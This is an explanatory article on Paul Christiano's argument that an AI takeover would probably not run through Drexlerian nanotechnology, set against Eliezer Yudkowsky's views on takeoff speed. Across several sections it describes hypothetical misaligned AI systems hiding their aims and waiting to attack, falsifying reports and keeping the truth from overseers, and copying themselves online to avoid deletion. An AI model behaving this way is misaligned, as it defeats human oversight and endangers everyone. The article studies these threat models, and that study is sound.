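# Paul Christiano's argument that AI takeover would probably not depend on nanotechnology

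## The 2022 exchange and what is in dispute

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its own future, whether or not they kill people in the process. Researchers who worry about takeover disagree about how likely it is, and they also disagree about how it would come about. One much-discussed account runs through nanotechnology: a very capable AI secretly builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, and it wins before anyone knows there is a fight. In June 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that events are very unlikely to go this way, because weaker AIs would already have killed people by more ordinary means or transformed human research. The Eliezer of the title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had told the nanotechnology story two weeks earlier in an essay called "AGI Ruin: A List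 of Lethalities". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work.)

Both men are known for their work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend; a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the problem, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Patel (2026) introduced him as its head in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November. Christiano also advises the Center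 for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense

Yudkowsky and Christiano were writing about a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has built, not the kinds already used in sunscreen and computer chips. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His central idea is a machine that moves a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place, so that a chemical bond forms exactly where the designer wants one. By repeating this step often enough,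 the machine could make solid objects with every atom in a planned position, including the parts of another machine like itself.

The idea matters in arguments about AI because the devices would copy themselves. If one device made a copy of itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be about a thousand devices after ten hours and about a billion after thirty. Whoever controlled the first device would therefore need hardly any industry of their own.

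Chemists today mix enormous numbers of molecules and let random collisions join them, using heat, solvents and catalysts to favour the wanted reaction. They don't steer individual molecules into place. Chipmakers do control where material goes, but they print patterns across a whole wafer at once, in features that are usually dozens of atoms wide or more. They also need some of the most expensive factories in the world, and chips can't make other chips. Physicists can position single atoms, though not in a way that resembles manufacturing. They have been able to do this since 1989, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface.

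Biotechnology comes closest to the nanotechnology Drexler described. Living cells copy themselves and contain molecular machines that join building blocks in the order a gene specifies. Biotechnologists use this machinery, but it works with a restricted set of materials, mostly in watery conditions, and its products are soft by an engineer's standards. Drexler envisioned stiff parts made of diamond-like carbon that would be far stronger and faster.

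Chemists have disputed whether such machines could work at all. The best-known critic, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that the machine's "fingers" would be too thick to work in so small a space and would stick to the atoms they were meant to release. Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky is different and does not depend on whether Smalley was right.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

"AGI Ruin" lists more than forty reasons why, in Yudkowsky's view, humanity is on course to build an AI that kills everyone. In item 2, he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest channel for affecting the world could work its way up to overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His example is nanotechnology, which he offers as a cautious lower bound on what such a system could do.

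In this scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and uses it to get people to make crude molecular machinery without knowing what they are helping with. That machinery builds better machines, which use sunlight and common elements in the air to copy themselves and spread around the planet unnoticed. They then act on a timer, and everyone on Earth dies at almost the same moment.

The rest of Yudkowsky's argument relies on several features of this story. The AI needs human help only at the very start, and the helpers do not know they are giving it. There is no visible build-up for a government or a company to react to. There is also no second attempt. Yudkowsky argues in item 3 of the list that developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but that a mistake with a system at this level leaves nobody to learn from it.

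Nanotechnology has a second role in "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky believed that the first developers of AGI would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one. As a stand-in for such an act, he described nanomachines destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. In his argument, the ability to build nanotechnology therefore indicates the power of both an AI that could end the world and one that could save it. This partly explains why Christiano's objection to one example affects so much of the essay's argument.

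An AI in the position Yudkowsky described would have what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to overcome all others combined. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* explains the term as "overwhelming hard power" and applies it to an AI company rather than an AI. Christiano pointed out that a company with that much power could dictate a new world order if it chose, however limited its stated aims, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

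A decisive strategic advantage is one means of takeover, but takeover could happen without it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 in which Christiano described takeover as a situation where AI systems "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and where anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That description doesn't require an AI to have overpowered the whole world. Christiano suggested in the same lecture series, also covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), that an AI might, for example, recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals off against each other.

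### Christiano's objection

Christiano's reply lists 19 numbered agreements with Yudkowsky, followed by 27 disagreements. He says the disagreements are "mostly stated without argument". The second, about nanotechnology, is one paragraph long.

Christiano agreed that if somebody were "magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI" and failed to align it, the rapid doom Yudkowsky described would follow. But he thought it very unlikely that the real world would ever be in that position. He argued that by the time there are AIs that can "overpower humans decisively with nanotech", other AIs "will either kill humans in more boring ways" or else have "radically advanced the state of human R&D".

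The disagreement is about what comes before the AI in Yudkowsky's story. Yudkowsky described a confrontation between an immensely capable system and a world much like that of 2022. Christiano answered that a world able to produce such a system would first have produced many somewhat weaker ones (precursor systems), which would already have changed the world.

The sentence describes two possibilities with different implications. In one, the precursor systems kill humanity with more familiar technology. Takeover then plainly does not depend on nanotechnology, because it has already happened, and whatever a later AI can do with molecular machines makes no difference to people.

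If the precursor systems instead mainly speed up research, the AI that can build nanotechnology would arrive in a world with much better science, and perhaps with better defences, better alignment methods, and some nanotechnology in human hands. A secret attack on an unprepared civilisation would then be much harder. But an AI might still use nanotechnology to take over later, against stronger opposition. Christiano did not explain in the paragraph why faster research would be enough to prevent this.

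Christiano also hedged the claim a little unevenly. He called Yudkowsky's picture "very unlikely", but his sentence about other AIs has no hedge. The hedged version is the safer reading of what he meant. It rests on slow takeoff, his view that AI will transform the economy and research over some years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

### Where the two agree

Christiano's list of agreements rules out several easy interpretations of "more boring ways". In Agreement 1, he says that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", which he considers much more likely than humanity destroying itself with some dangerous physical technology.

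In Agreement 7, Christiano wrote that there is a good chance a takeover would look like an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He thought it quite possible that humans would hasten such a coup by giving AI systems control of armed robots. But he thought this would make little difference to the timing. He estimated that less than a year separates a world in which AI is only involved in research from one in which AI controls everything and killer robots are everywhere.

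In agreement 11, Christiano saw very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control over its future if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. This is close to the general claim in Yudkowsky's item 2, without the nanotechnology. Neither man expected that people could contain such a system just because it started as software in a building.

He also accepted that there may be no clear alarm beforehand. In agreement 2, he wrote that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until it was already serious. He expected weaker AIs to come first and be visible to everyone, but he did not assume that people would draw the right conclusion from them.

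Two of Christiano's remarks appear to conflict. In agreement 7, he complained that people keep rounding the risk of a coup down to "more boring stories" that suit their existing ideas about the world. Further down, he predicted that AI would kill people in "more boring ways" than Yudkowsky imagined. The remarks are consistent if "boring" refers to different things. The complaint is about stories that leave out the coup, whereas the prediction may well include a coup, carried out with recognisable kinds of weapons, factories and institutions instead of self-copying molecular machines.

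### What Christiano did not claim

Christiano did not argue that nanotechnology is impossible. In his next disagreement, he assumes that AI systems able to develop "molecular nanotech" may arrive, and discusses what earlier systems would have done by then. His claim is about which AIs come first, so proof that Drexler's machines can work would not refute it. If they were shown to be unworkable, Yudkowsky would lose his example but could still make his more general claim that a superior mind would find some route to overwhelming power.

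The "slow takeoff" Christiano expected is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming power with little in between. In agreement 8 he wrote that most of the intellectual world "wildly" overestimates how long it will take to get from AI with a large impact to a world transformed beyond recognition. He expected years rather than decades, and saw a real chance of months. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that once AI can do all of the work of AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. "Slow" also describes only the period before a takeover, and the takeover itself could be very quick.

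The claim is not reassuring, because conventional weapons can also kill people and Christiano's estimates of the danger are high. In the September 2026 statement he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, while stressing that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. In November he told Patel that the risk for the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%. In the lecture that Wells reported, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development carries on as fast as possible. That last figure assumes that nobody slows down and the September figures do not, which explains at least some of the difference between 15% and a coin flip. If developers build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment than they have now, he expects humanity to lose control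 of it for good, and he thinks most people could die.

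## Christiano's case that other routes come first

Christiano's paragraph about nanotechnology gives a conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it. The rest of the reasoning is in his other disagreements with Yudkowsky, and in essays and interviews from before and after 2022. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, developers will have built weaker precursor systems.
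2. These precursor systems will be powerful enough either to take over or to speed up research enormously.
3. If they take over, they will do it with the weapons, factories and institutions of the time, so the takeover will not depend on nanotechnology.
4. If they speed up research instead, the AI that can build nanotechnology will arrive in a world with far better science and probably better defences.
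5. An AI is therefore very unlikely to use nanotechnology against a world as unprepared as the one in Yudkowsky's scenario.

The argument depends most on step 2, because the conclusion follows only if there is no third possibility. The precursor systems might be harmless and only modestly useful until a much more capable successor appears. They might exist for just a few weeks, inside one company's data centre, before being replaced by that successor. Or they might be able to do much more than they show. In any of these cases, the AI that can build nanotechnology would arrive in a world much like the one Yudkowsky described. Christiano's wider case includes reasons to think that all three are unlikely.

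### Growth before overwhelming power

Christiano made his main case for slow takeoff in "Takeoff Speeds", an essay from February 2018. He argued that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of AGI would affect the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both claims are true, the world will have changed dramatically before AGI arrives.

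He thought that this reasoning had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with slightly too little uranium for a chain reaction hardly explodes at all. The best argument he knew for a similar jump in AI was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, even though their brains are built alike. He found this argument weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even AIs that fall short of AGI as useful as they can.

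Christiano also proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise any four years containing a one-year doubling would count. The world economy has lately grown by around 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano therefore expected that, before output doubled in a single year, the world would go through several years of growth faster than any large economy has sustained.

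Whether this happens depends on how fast AI output grows. A comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output. Growth in AI output nearly doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output made up the difference, so the economy narrowly passes Christiano's test.

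It fails if growth is faster. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was about an eighth of human output, and the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before. Both claims about worse versions coming first could be true in that world, and people would still have very little time to benefit from them.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as cited by the research group AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. By these definitions, Christiano expects a moderate takeoff.

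In December 2021, Christiano explained the pace he expected on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, AXRP. The cost of getting a given result from AI was halving roughly every year. That made little difference to the economy at the time, since having twice as many neural networks to drive cars doesn't get much more done. But once AI systems can replace human researchers and workers, halving their cost is like doubling the workforce. Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the gap being only a month.

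He was much less sure when this period would begin. In 2021 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be greatly speeding up most human work within 20 years, and a 50% chance within 40. He called himself "more hobbyist than expert" on the economics, but he did have a historical argument. World output once took ten thousand years or more to double and now takes about twenty. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and more ideas. That loop broke when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Christiano suggested that AI could restore it, because extra output can pay for extra AI workers.

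The length of this period matters more to the argument about nanotechnology than its starting date. Cheap AI researchers could transform software, mathematics and much of the theory behind chemistry within a few years, but building new factories and physical defences against an unfamiliar weapon would take longer. The lower end of Christiano's range therefore supports step 4 much less than the upper end does.

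### Self-improvement as ordinary research

An AI that improves itself could make the intermediate period very short. In the version Christiano described to Filan, AI systems become really good at AI research before anything else. They go through many generations of improvement inside a laboratory while the world outside hardly changes. Then they come out, look at the machinery that already exists, and take over the world in something like 45 seconds.

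Christiano disputes this story in his fourth disagreement. He expects a self-improving AI to work the way human researchers do, by having ideas, running experiments and fixing what fails. He thinks AI systems will get better at this work gradually, with no special moment when one becomes smart enough to improve itself and everything changes. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the order of events. To Christiano, Yudkowsky seems to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI makes superhuman contributions in any other field, and Christiano sees little reason to expect that.

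Christiano gave Filan a numerical example. Suppose human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year. When the AI systems become as good at this research as the humans, they amount to a second research team of the same size. Progress then goes about twice as fast, so the next doubling takes something like six months to a year, rather than a week.

Extending his example shows how quickly research could speed up afterwards. If every doubling of AI productivity also doubles the AI team's contribution, and research speeds up in proportion, the next four doublings take 6, 4, 2.4 and 1.3 months. After about 14 months, the AI systems are sixteen times as productive. Real research would probably go more slowly, because the easy discoveries run out and experiments need computers, and Christiano did expect progress to slow. Most of the time in this example passes near the start, when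 the AI systems are about as good as people. That supports his claim that there will be precursor systems, but it also means that the systems just below the nanotechnology-capable one may have very little time to act.

He argued that during those months AI and computer hardware would already be among the most important industries in the world, and that systems that matched humans at AI research would match them at many other jobs too. He imagined a $500 billion project at Google that was automating Google and the firms around it, with its government treating it as a strategic asset and the whole world watching. He granted that such a company might put most of its AI to work on improving AI, because the returns there would be highest, but he thought it could hardly do this unnoticed.

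Filan asked whether somebody might instead find a single missing insight, such as an equation for intelligence, that changed everything at once. Christiano answered that people rarely overlook a simple idea that makes an enormous difference when a field has billions of dollars behind it, though he did not claim to know that no such insight exists. An algorithm that helped as much as a computer ten times larger would be an exceptional find. He said periodic big wins by small, lucky groups would move him towards the fast view, but he expected progress to become more boring and predictable as the field grew.

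### Why a powerful AI would have less powerful predecessors on show

Precursor systems cannot advance human research if they hide what they can do. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that avoid major technical achievements because they are waiting for a better moment to cause trouble. Christiano's third disagreement is that training works against this. Developers train an AI by scoring its work and adjusting the network, in many small steps, towards whatever scored better; the standard method is stochastic gradient descent. If they give high scores for impressive work, a system that holds back scores lower than one that does its best, so the adjustments push it towards doing its best. Christiano concluded that by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, there will "definitely" have been systems that did something slightly less impressive.

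The training argument makes surprising capabilities less likely, but it doesn't make betrayal less likely. Christiano accepts, in agreement 15, that at some level of capability a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to do well in training, since doing well is how it keeps its influence over the world. A misaligned system could therefore demonstrate its skill in chemistry while concealing what it wanted to use that skill for.

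It also covers only the abilities that developers score. Eli Tyre objected in March 2023 that an AI may learn while it is running as well as in training. During a long project, it might pick up knowledge or combine two ideas in a way that no training run rewarded or penalised. Developers could also score what a system achieves with what it learns on the job, and would have good commercial reasons to do so. Training would then penalise holding back again. But this only helps with kinds of learning that appear in training, and a system could still work out something new after its last round of adjustments. Tyre's point therefore weakens "definitely" more than the general expectation of visible predecessors.

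Christiano's fifteenth disagreement is about how AI would come to build something like nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody can train an AI on millions of safe tasks and then trust it to behave safely on a task as different as building nanotechnology. Christiano replied that early transformative systems will probably not make such a leap. He expects developers to train them on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine the resulting abilities in large collaborative projects. These projects will involve many humans at first and become more automated over time.

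If Christiano is right, a nanotechnology programme would resemble an industry, with some systems predicting how molecules behave, others planning syntheses or designing instruments, and others checking the results. Most of these abilities would be worth money long before the first self-copying machine existed, and people would use them in medicine and materials science. This is the best support for the claim that human research would already have advanced radically. The support weakens as humans become less involved, because a fully automated project could complete its last steps in secret.

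The speed and low cost of AI systems are another reason to expect a large impact before nanotechnology. In disagreement 22, Christiano argues that these advantages should let AI systems transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do. A million cheap AI workers of ordinary talent could run an economy or double the pace of a research field. Designing Drexler's machines in secret, with little trial and error, would require much closer to superhuman understanding.

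He applied the same reasoning to safety research, arguing in disagreement 7 that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research could probably also greatly accelerate work on alignment. He acknowledged that this would not solve the problem, and told Filan he wasn't sure it made him much more optimistic. Christiano also expected well-behaved AI to use up some of the opportunities, or free energy, that a misaligned system would need for explosive growth.

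### Takeover without new physics

If the precursor systems are dangerous instead, step 3 requires a way for them to take over without molecular machines. Before 2022, Christiano had already described several. His March 2019 essay "What failure looks like" first rejects the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. It then describes two other ways humans could lose control.

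The slower route comes from AI that is very good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. As such systems take over more of the work in companies and governments, the figures keep improving while human reasoning has less and less influence on what happens. The faster route involves systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then causes some of them to fail or defect, which worsens the crisis and leads other systems to do the same, until people can no longer recover control.

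"Another (outer) alignment failure story", from April 2021, describes the slower version in more detail. AI systems run factories, investment and eventually much of the monitoring of other AI systems. People notice things going wrong and respond with better sensors and stricter oversight, most of it automated. These fixes work for a time. But the systems are trained to produce results that look good to people, and in the end the most reliable way to do that is to control what people see.

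Christiano described the same kind of world in his interview with Filan. He compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee, except that there might be 100 billion AI systems of human ability and only 10 billion people. The AI systems would then be doing nearly all the work and, unless people were very careful, running most of the militaries that mattered. If humans then decided that delegating so much had been a mistake, they might find that the AI systems had "grabbed the machinery" humans would need to delegate to anyone else.

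Christiano expected most people not to resist much. By default, he pictured humans as like a rich person who owns a great deal on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but never manages to find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He thought violent conflict was more likely if humans tried hard to switch the systems off. Humans would be a small minority, and the AI systems would probably crush them easily.

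This would require large numbers of AI systems, control over important machinery, and some way for the systems to act together, but no AI would need to understand anything that people don't. Christiano offered two explanations of how the systems might come to act together. In the one he found more plausible, each system wants good scores from its trainers, and all of them would benefit from seizing the process that produces the scores. For example, trainers might catch a logistics AI falsifying its delivery times and penalise it. The AI could learn from this to be honest, or it could learn to make sure that next time the truth never reaches the data centre. In the other explanation, which he called "radically more speculative", systems with arbitrary goals behave well until they see a chance to grab influence, and a few defections set off many more.

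Filan asked why people wouldn't fix such problems while they were still small. Christiano replied that they would, and that the fixes would work. If a system cheats to get a good weekly review, its developers can also judge it on the following month. Such fixes remove every failure developers have seen, so any that remain occur over a longer timescale or at a larger scale than any seen before. Meanwhile, poorly aligned systems could do much valuable work, just as an employee who cares only about performance reviews can still be a good engineer.

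The two outcomes in Christiano's sentence can both happen. The same AI systems could transform human research for several years and then take over. Better science would not prevent the takeover, but the systems would still not need nanotechnology for it, because they would already be running the factories and the armies.

Christiano's argument is weakest on timing, because handing over the economy and the armed forces takes longer than training a new model. An AI that could build nanotechnology might appear when the handover had barely begun. Christiano estimates that less than a year separates AI used only in research from "killer robots everywhere", which supports his argument by implying that the handover could be very fast. But his estimate also implies that an ordinary takeover and one launched from a research laboratory could come within months of each other, making it hard to be confident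 about which would come first.

### How likely he has thought takeover is

Christiano has estimated the danger several times, and the estimates measure different things. In December 2021 he told Filan that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, averaged over worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails. He expected humanity to lose close to 100% of its potential if alignment failed completely, so the figure is roughly equivalent to a 10–20% chance of complete failure.

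Christiano gave a 22% probability of AI takeover in "My views on 'doom'", a short post from April 2023. This was made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for only 11 points of that, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining 9. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within those ten years. He described the numbers as best guesses that changed from day to day.

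The 2023 figures imply that about half of takeovers would not kill most people within that decade, which fits the gradual loss of control in his stories better than Yudkowsky's scenario. The figures don't include the share of takeovers that would involve nanotechnology. His later estimates are higher for the time they cover. The 15% he gave in September 2026 was for the next three years alone.

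## Yudkowsky's case that weaker systems may change little

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered Christiano's paragraph about nanotechnology directly. His comments under the 2022 post were about other points. He responded most fully to the reasoning behind the paragraph nine months before the post, in September 2021, after the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him to respond to "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano joined that evening and argued with him.

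In the debate, Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that weaker AIs would kill people first or transform human research. He thought a dangerous AI would wait to attack until it was almost certain to succeed, and that useful AI would struggle to change a heavily regulated world. He also thought an AI with nearly all the technology of a world-ending one might still have very little of its effect.

### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

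In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a very intelligent system could kill everyone. He means that if a human can think of a plan that would work, a far more intelligent system can use that plan or a better one. The AI might win in a way nobody can foresee, but he argues that people should not expect to do better against it than they would against the plan they can foresee. He had explained this in September 2021 in written exchanges with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work.

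Two commenters under Christiano's post, leogao and Nicholas Kross, also took nanotechnology as an example of a more general danger. In a 2024 forum exchange, one of Yudkowsky's defenders described other ways a vastly more capable AI might win. It might learn to inspire the kind of devotion a prophet does, or it might read a whole country's private documents and use blackmail to gain control of nuclear weapons.

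Item 3 of "AGI Ruin" supports this reading by listing five kinds of system with which developers must not make a serious mistake. Two could build nanotechnology, one with permission and the other by getting online and paying somebody to combine the ingredients. A third could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. A fourth could treat people as "manipulable machinery" through any two-way channel. The fifth could improve itself until it could either get nanotechnology built without permission or manipulate people in this way. An AI that takes over by manipulating people may never need nanotechnology.

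If nanotechnology is only an example, Christiano can't refute Yudkowsky's general claim by showing that it would come late. But most of his objection still holds, because it concerns what happens before any AI has such a large lead, whatever method that AI then uses. The lower-bound reading also helps him in one respect, because if there are easier ways to take over than nanotechnology, a weaker AI could use them sooner. An AI that gained power through persuasion before anyone could build self-copying machines would be taking over in one of the "more boring ways" Christiano predicted. He and Yudkowsky could still disagree about how much the world would have changed by then.

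Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if nanotechnology were more than an example. In his 2021 commentary, the AI that kills everyone is the one that "foomed and got nanotech", where "foom" is his word for runaway self-improvement. He added that the AI technology of six months earlier "did not do 95% of a foom and get 95% of the nanotech". This is probably the closest he came to directly answering the argument Christiano would make in 2022.

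### Systems that almost work

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that slightly worse versions of a very powerful AI would come first, but he denied that their effects had to be almost as large. An earlier AI might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence or 95% of its effect on the world.

His main example was the chimpanzee, which he reckoned has at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Yudkowsky thought we can still learn something about how minds work from this comparison, even if evolution, unlike AI developers, was not aiming at usefulness. Evolution made a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape while selecting for skills like chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the result could eventually build nuclear power plants. So a small change in design can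 hugely increase general ability, and AI developers might come across one too. Tallinn, who also found Christiano's point about evolution unconvincing, remarked that driving fast towards a cliff does not cushion the fall.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Suppose two reactors each start with a million fissions, and each fission causes an average of 0.999 more in one reactor and 1.001 more in the other. After 10,000 rounds, the first reactor is down to about 45 fissions per round and the second is up to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky wrote that there was certainly an almost-critical reactor before the critical one, but only an hour earlier.

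Christiano answered that his claim was about what an earlier system could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology it would contain. If the AI that ends the world can go through runaway self-improvement in a day, he expected that an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and so would have done it first. He agreed that individual projects often go from failure to success when somebody finds a missing trick, but he thought this was much rarer at the frontier of a well-funded field, where people have already found the easy gains. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, made a large jump because a big laboratory had taken up a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

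Yudkowsky doubted that investment would cover every promising path. People were spending plenty on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and governments were spending plenty on weapons when physicists built the first atomic bomb, but little of that money had gone to the designs that turned out to matter. AI companies could likewise invest a trillion dollars and still miss the dangerous system, if it was "a weird prototype off to one side". Christiano granted that the pace of investment mattered, and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

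Yudkowsky's examples prove that near-misses can have little effect, but not how likely this is for AI. His defender in the 2024 exchange made the more modest argument, harder to dismiss, that nobody has a theory of how much ability a given investment in AI will produce. Averaging over all the possibilities gives a smooth curve, but that smoothness comes from ignorance and isn't evidence that the real curve is smooth. Without such a theory, nobody can count on a jump either.

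In his exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky imagined Christiano's side arguing that evolution had happened to produce a jet engine, while human engineers would build propeller planes first because slow planes are still worth money. He accepted a weak version of this argument and called GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, a paper aeroplane. But he saw no particular reason to think that weaker AI systems, the propeller planes in this analogy, would double the world economy before somebody built the jet.

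### Waiting for a safe moment to attack

A precursor system might be dangerous and still do no visible harm. Yudkowsky compared an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators with one that can hide all of it, which might come only two hours later. An AI has a reason to do nothing if it expects to get caught and to attack if it is sure of escaping notice, so a gradual rise in ability would produce a sudden change in behaviour.

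He described the process in more detail to Tallinn:

- The AI works out that it could get more of what it wants by taking control. It may plot openly at first, because it has not yet realised that it should hide this. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that such a period would occur.
- Its operators may train the plotting away, or the AI may learn that they are watching and stop. Either way, Yudkowsky expected them to conclude that the problem was solved.
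- The AI waits while its chance of success rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%.
- It attacks when waiting any longer would cost it more than it gained. The main cost in Yudkowsky's example is that distant galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands.

Yudkowsky expected that people would notice nothing until the last step, though he allowed for mistakes, such as a young AI copying itself onto the internet too early because it expected its developers to delete it. He doubted that catching such a mistake would lead governments to do anything useful. He wrote that Covid-19 had already killed 600,000 Americans and that American institutions had changed very little in response.

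Christiano did not address this argument in the chat. His 2022 argument from training answers part of it, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over would still have good reason to do excellent research. Concealment is therefore a strong reason to doubt that weaker AIs would kill people first, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would transform research.

Waiting is also risky for an AI if there are many similar systems. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI would act sooner if it expected humans to start up a competing superintelligence. The AI he describes can wait until it is nearly certain to succeed because it faces little competition. Christiano expected several companies to have comparable systems and to keep replacing them with better ones. A misaligned AI a few months from being replaced might attack even with a much lower chance of success, and failed attacks would at least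 give people some warning.

### Growth near 5% until the end

"Takeoff Speeds" describes fast takeoff as a jump in economic growth from 3% a year to 3,000%, without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't expect such a jump. In his central forecast, growth stays at about 5% a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". At 5% a year the economy takes about 14 years to double, so his forecast doesn't include the four-year doubling that Christiano expected to come first.

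The forecast comes largely from his view of institutions. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Laws already stopped people from building houses, and they would stop AIs too. He thought the economy had become resistant to small amounts of cleverness. For example, someone who wanted to offer digital money could not just build a 10% better version of e-gold, an early online currency, because e-gold was already illegal. They had to invent Bitcoin, which governments could not easily shut down. By analogy, AI would have a large economic effect only once it was clever enough to get around governments, and by then it would be extremely dangerous.

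Christiano replied that AI could improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky countered that the entire developed world refuses open borders, so governments can all make what he considered the same mistake without coordinating. Christiano also argued that AI could become enormous without most of the economy adopting it. Google already made up about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%.

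Yudkowsky's vaccine example describes a world in which research has become extremely fast but its products still reach people slowly. Christiano's 2022 sentence requires only the fast research, so it could hold even in that world. But somebody has to manufacture defences, pay for them and get permission to use them. If Yudkowsky was right about institutions, an AI able to build nanotechnology could arrive when science is excellent but defences are still poor.

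Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would separate their views. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and suggested betting on that. Yudkowsky said that such growth would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own if AI had clearly caused it, though his view did not rule it out. They had more trouble finding an early sign that would favour Yudkowsky. He would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed without AGI, and in that case he could imagine self-driving cars, far better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions.

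Christiano thought that a view that allowed so many outcomes deserved no credit when AI surprised people. His own rough forecast was that the value of Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said that he himself had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

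### How much warning self-improvement would leave

Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but expected the interval to be tiny. He wrote that humans took about 10,000 years, an eyeblink in evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. The equivalent interval for AI might be a month, or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each improvement leads to less than one more on average until the system crosses a threshold, after which improvements multiply.

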